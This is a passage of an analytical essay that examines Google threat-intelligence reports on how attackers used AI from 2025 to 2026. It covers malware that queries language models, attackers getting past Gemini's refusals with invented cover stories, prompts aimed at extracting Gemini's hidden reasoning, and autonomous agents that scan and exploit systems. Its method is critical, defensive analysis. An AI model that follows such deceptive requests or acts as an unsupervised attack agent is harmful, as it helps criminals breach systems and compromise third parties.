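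"Novel" is also a demanding standard. GTIG told TechTarget that the hackers had researched existing, published techniques. But an old technique can do more harm if more people can use it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster or more numerous. Neither requires a new kind of attack. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for previously demanding stages of an attack.

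GTIG writes that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume" and helps less skilled ones develop tools and adopt existing techniques more quickly, but it doesn't measure either effect. It gives no estimate of hours saved or additional attacks, so even the productivity gains are an inference from what people asked for. In the webcam case, the group kept repeating its request, which GTIG thought might indicate frustration with Gemini's answers.

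Other companies had reached similar conclusions. SC Media notes that Microsoft and OpenAI described hackers' use of ChatGPT in 2024 as limited and experimental. Like Google, both had a stake in the product they were reporting on. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, a security company, told TechTarget that his team also saw attackers using AI mainly for efficiency and had found no sophisticated or previously unseen malware made with it. Check Point's support is more independent, although the company couldn't see the Gemini prompts either.

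Some of the coverage claimed more than GTIG's evidence supported. Lazzaro (2025) wrote in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* that hackers "have not been able to" generate novel attack methods with Gemini. GTIG had reported only that it saw no sign of this among the groups it tracked.

Google also had reasons to favour this conclusion. It suited the company to find its product useful but safe, and Walker argued in his essay that defenders were still ahead "for now" and called for policies to keep American AI companies in the lead. GTIG did publish some unflattering details, including the code that Gemini wrote for North Korean hackers. But outsiders can't examine the prompts, and without a refusal rate they can't tell whether those cases were rare.

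GTIG expected hackers' use of AI to change as they adopted newer systems. In November 2025, it reported that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains, and in its May 2026 report, it described their use of AI as "industrial-scale".

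## AI-enabled malware, model copying and agents in Google's later reports

GTIG published five more reports between November 2025 and November 2026. The January 2025 analysis relied on Gemini prompts, while the later reports also draw on malware samples, investigations of break-ins and servers that attackers left exposed. These sources let GTIG describe attacks in which nobody had used Gemini. In several cases, though, its only evidence was an unfinished tool, or it inferred AI's role from the style of some code.

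### Malware that calls a language model

AI-enabled malware sends a request to a language model while it runs, then carries out the code or commands that come back. Ordinary malware already contains its instructions, so antivirus software can often recognise a known program by its code. In November 2025, GTIG reported the first AI-enabled malware it had seen. It said attackers were using this malware in active operations, which it called "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

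The best evidence of AI-enabled malware is PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine in June 2025. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim made pictures, the program contacted Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. The model wrote commands to gather information about the computer and copy the victim's documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, also reported the malware, calling it LAMEHUG.

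The model seems to have added little to the theft itself. PROMPTSTEAL sent it fixed requests for routine commands that a programmer could have written into the malware. Leaving the commands out may have made the malware harder to recognise, but it also made it dependent on an outside service that could cut it off. The developers evidently thought the idea was worth pursuing, since later samples were better disguised.

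PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG also found in June 2025, was more ambitious but less complete. Its developer meant it to get new versions of its own code from Gemini, in one variant every hour, to avoid detection by antivirus software. But the function that replaced the old code was switched off, and GTIG judged that the program couldn't compromise a device or a network.

The table covers these two programs and four others from the reports of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026.

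| Malware | What it used a model for | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands to collect files | Attacks on Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching for passwords and keys with AI tools already on the victim's computer | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code | Unfinished |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts to search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
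| HONESTCUE | Writing code that fetches more malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Working out where to tap on a phone's screen | Detailed analysis, but no victims identified |

GTIG's November list had five programs, three of which it had seen in operations. One of these, FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to get past AI security tools, but GTIG doesn't describe it as calling a model. Only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT therefore support the claim about active operations. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, was more cautious. She wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, which fits the evidence better.

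The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described the HONESTCUE malware in its February 2026 report and suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was testing it. The request HONESTCUE sends to Gemini would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know it came from malware, so Gemini would be unlikely to refuse it.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET discovered, lets the model control more of the malware's behavior. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini's reply determines where the malware taps or swipes. Earlier accounts had described it using Gemini only to keep the malicious app running. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators could supply other goals, and inferred from this design that they probably meant the malware to do much more. The operators can also change the malware's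 Gemini access keys remotely, so closing one account wouldn't necessarily stop it.

The May report also calls CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM "AI-enabled". Russia-linked hackers used both against Ukrainian organisations. A model had written large amounts of pointless code to hide the malicious part. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Because the model was used before the attacks began, this is closer to the coding help reported in January 2025 than to PROMPTSPY.

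### Refusals and account closures

In January 2025, GTIG reported that every jailbreak attempt it saw failed. By November, some groups had misrepresented their identity and purpose and obtained help that Gemini would otherwise have refused. GTIG acknowledged that one Chinese group received information it could use to exploit a system it had already compromised, but noted that the same questions would have been harmless from someone with an honest purpose. This makes it difficult for any safeguard that relies only on the conversation to tell malicious requests from honest ones.

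Google closed the accounts and projects involved. Google DeepMind used the cases to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use. GTIG said these changes enabled Gemini to refuse such requests in future, but gave no test results. The reports of February and May 2026 describe more groups approaching Gemini with invented stories, so the changes had not stopped attackers from trying.

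A refusal doesn't necessarily drive a hacker away. GTIG's February report describes a Chinese group, UNC795, that consulted Gemini several days a week for help with its code and research, even though Gemini refused its attempts to create prohibited tools.

Account closures have a similar weakness. In May, GTIG described services that give attackers anonymous access to premium models and register new accounts automatically. Losing an account would be a minor inconvenience for a customer of such a service.

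Watching attackers' accounts can be more useful than closing them. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. GTIG reported in November that this disclosure helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

### "No breakthrough capabilities"

Three months after announcing a new operational phase in AI misuse, GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It also said experimental AI-enabled malware had brought no revolutionary change.

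These statements don't strictly contradict the November report, since attackers can use AI in a new way without becoming much more dangerous. But a reader of the November summary could easily have expected more than a handful of experiments and two programs in operation.

GTIG's February report improved on the earlier evidence by connecting some Gemini use to later attacks. A group called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, researched people in Pakistan and soon added similar targets to its campaign, but GTIG saw no direct targeting as a result of the research. The link is much stronger for UNC6418, though that group might have found the same addresses with a search engine.

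People used Gemini to make articles and other material for influence operations, but GTIG reported in both February and May that it had not found this material in circulation. It did find suspected AI voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitated real journalists in manipulated videos. By November 2026, people were trying to build larger operations. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a platform that a commercial contractor was building with help from Gemini to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. That number is a design target, and even a huge network can reach almost nobody, as happened with DRAGONBRIDGE.

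### Copying Gemini

The February report also covers model extraction by distillation, which means training another model on Gemini's answers. GTIG described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary it normally shows users. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested to GTIG that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

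Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was under way and, in GTIG's words, "lowered the risk of this particular attack". GTIG says this protected the internal reasoning, but it doesn't say how many prompts Gemini answered before the defences took effect. The ordinary answers could also have had some value as training material. Google has defences that can make a copied model perform worse, though GTIG doesn't explain how well they work.

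GTIG traced extraction attempts to researchers and to private companies around the world. It named none of the companies, so outsiders can't check the attribution or hear the companies' side. It saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers and propagandists it tracked in 2025.

Google is also the injured party when its models are copied. GTIG calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft and a breach of Google's terms of service, but distillation is a common technique, and Google Cloud offers it to customers. GTIG accepts that ordinary users are not usually at risk. The main danger to other people would come from a copy that had Gemini's abilities without its safeguards, a possibility GTIG raises without giving an example.

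In the 2024 press data, nearly all attacks on AI systems were research demonstrations. The extraction campaign doesn't prove that real attacks became more common, because journalists could hardly have noticed 100,000 prompts to a private service. GTIG does report an increase in attempts but gives no yearly figures.

### The first zero-day linked to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals were planning to use this one against many targets at once. It let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, but they still needed a valid username and password.

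GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations, had unusually tidy formatting and included an invented severity score. The type of flaw was also consistent with AI use. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, whereas a language model can sometimes detect this kind of contradiction.

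The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote all or most of it. The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker. People found logic errors like this long before language models existed, and a person could have spotted the exception and then asked a chatbot to write the code.

GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but gave no separate reason for this. Many models typically produce tutorial-style comments and tidy code, so these features would be weak evidence for ruling out any particular model. Google could have searched its own records for matching requests, but GTIG doesn't mention a search.

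GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported as fact that Google had stopped the attack before it started. The criminals planned a mass attack, but nobody can tell how many systems they would have entered, especially since they needed working passwords first.

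John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, went further in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), saying that for every zero-day Google could trace to AI, there were "probably many more out there". A careful attacker could delete the comments and the invented score, which would remove much of the evidence GTIG relied on, so his claim is plausible but nobody has a reliable count.

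State-backed groups were interested in the same kind of work. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG thought the group could not practically have managed so many without AI.

### Attacks on AI suppliers

Companies that build AI products install a lot of software from other people. In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these components to get into the systems of everyone who uses it. GTIG reported in May that a criminal group called TeamPCP had begun to target AI environments and the software they depend on. Evidence from these break-ins showed attackers trying to move from the compromised AI software into the wider network and using their access for ransomware and extortion.

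These attackers valued the AI software mainly for what it was connected to. Techzine reports that by September, AI models and their configurations had also become key targets, alongside passwords and access keys. A criminal with stolen access can use an expensive model while the victim pays, and any investigation of the account would lead to the victim first.

### Agents in live intrusions

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. In February 2026, GTIG saw growing interest in agents among attackers but no evidence that attackers had used them in real attacks. By May, a suspected Chinese group had used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools looked for possible weaknesses and checked them. GTIG didn't mention a successful break-in.

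The Google Threat Intelligence Group report of 8 September 2026 describes a clearer case from the second quarter of that year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker probably seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses and collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, fixing errors and changing internet addresses as they went. CyberInsider reports that they did this without continuous human input and compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

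The attacker built and launched the whole operation in under six hours. The hacking techniques were not new, but GTIG considered the agents' speed and independence significant. The time the agents saved is hard to judge without knowing how long a skilled person with ordinary scanning tools would have taken.

A person still chose the goal, wrote or obtained the instructions, and apparently made the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* suggests that agents also compromised the cloud system. SiliconANGLE is more specific about the order of events and, like CyberInsider, reports that the break-in happened before the agents were used.

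According to CyberInsider, the same report also describes an exposed server running an agent platform called Recon, whose dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. It also describes a Chinese espionage group's unsuccessful attempt to build an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next.

As of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. On 16 November, it published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The report's main evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which GTIG found on an exposed server.

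When a software maker fixes a flaw, the change in the code can reveal what was wrong. Riley explains that exploit_agent continually compared popular web software before and after each fix, used several language models to work out the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. Such an exploit works against anyone who has not yet installed the update. The server also held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

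Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes GTIG's claim that attackers had for the first time managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". That claim covers finding a flaw and using it to get in. Otto goes further and describes an attack that AI ran with no human at any stage of the intrusion. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing hidden remote controls on websites, but neither Riley nor Otto reports whether an agent or a person ran them. Someone had to set the system up and supply its access keys.

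The November finding doesn't quite fill the gap that GTIG identified in September, either. CyberInsider reports that the September statement concerned zero-days, while exploit_agent targeted flaws that software makers had already fixed. Riley treats the November finding as a direct reversal of the September statement. Finding an unknown flaw is usually harder than working backwards from a published fix, although GTIG thinks attackers may find the easier task more efficient.

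The claim that exploit_agent carried out the break-ins is also partly an inference. The server held a working attack system alongside stolen data, which is strong circumstantial evidence, but it also held more conventional tools that could have been used to steal some of that data. Neither press account gives the number of sites the agents entered on their own. The "Russian-speaking" label is based on comments in the code, and GTIG named no group or government.

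Other attackers used agents for separate steps. One used an open-source framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another ran a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. Security testers use frameworks like these to look, with permission, for weaknesses. According to Riley, agents running without restrictions leave a lot of traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

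The most practical consequence may be that organisations have less time to install updates. Riley reports that researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, within a day of their disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. But Otto notes that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

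Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest.

Google's language had changed a great deal since February. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes the company calling attackers' adoption of agent frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed". Google had more evidence for this than for its 2025 claim of a "new operational phase", since agents had now taken part in several real intrusions. It also had a commercial interest, as a companion post, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), paired the findings with an advertisement for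 the company's AI security product.

Outside Google, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Telegram to direct an agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent found targets and their weaknesses, obtained exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage came from vulnerabilities the hacker exploited by hand.
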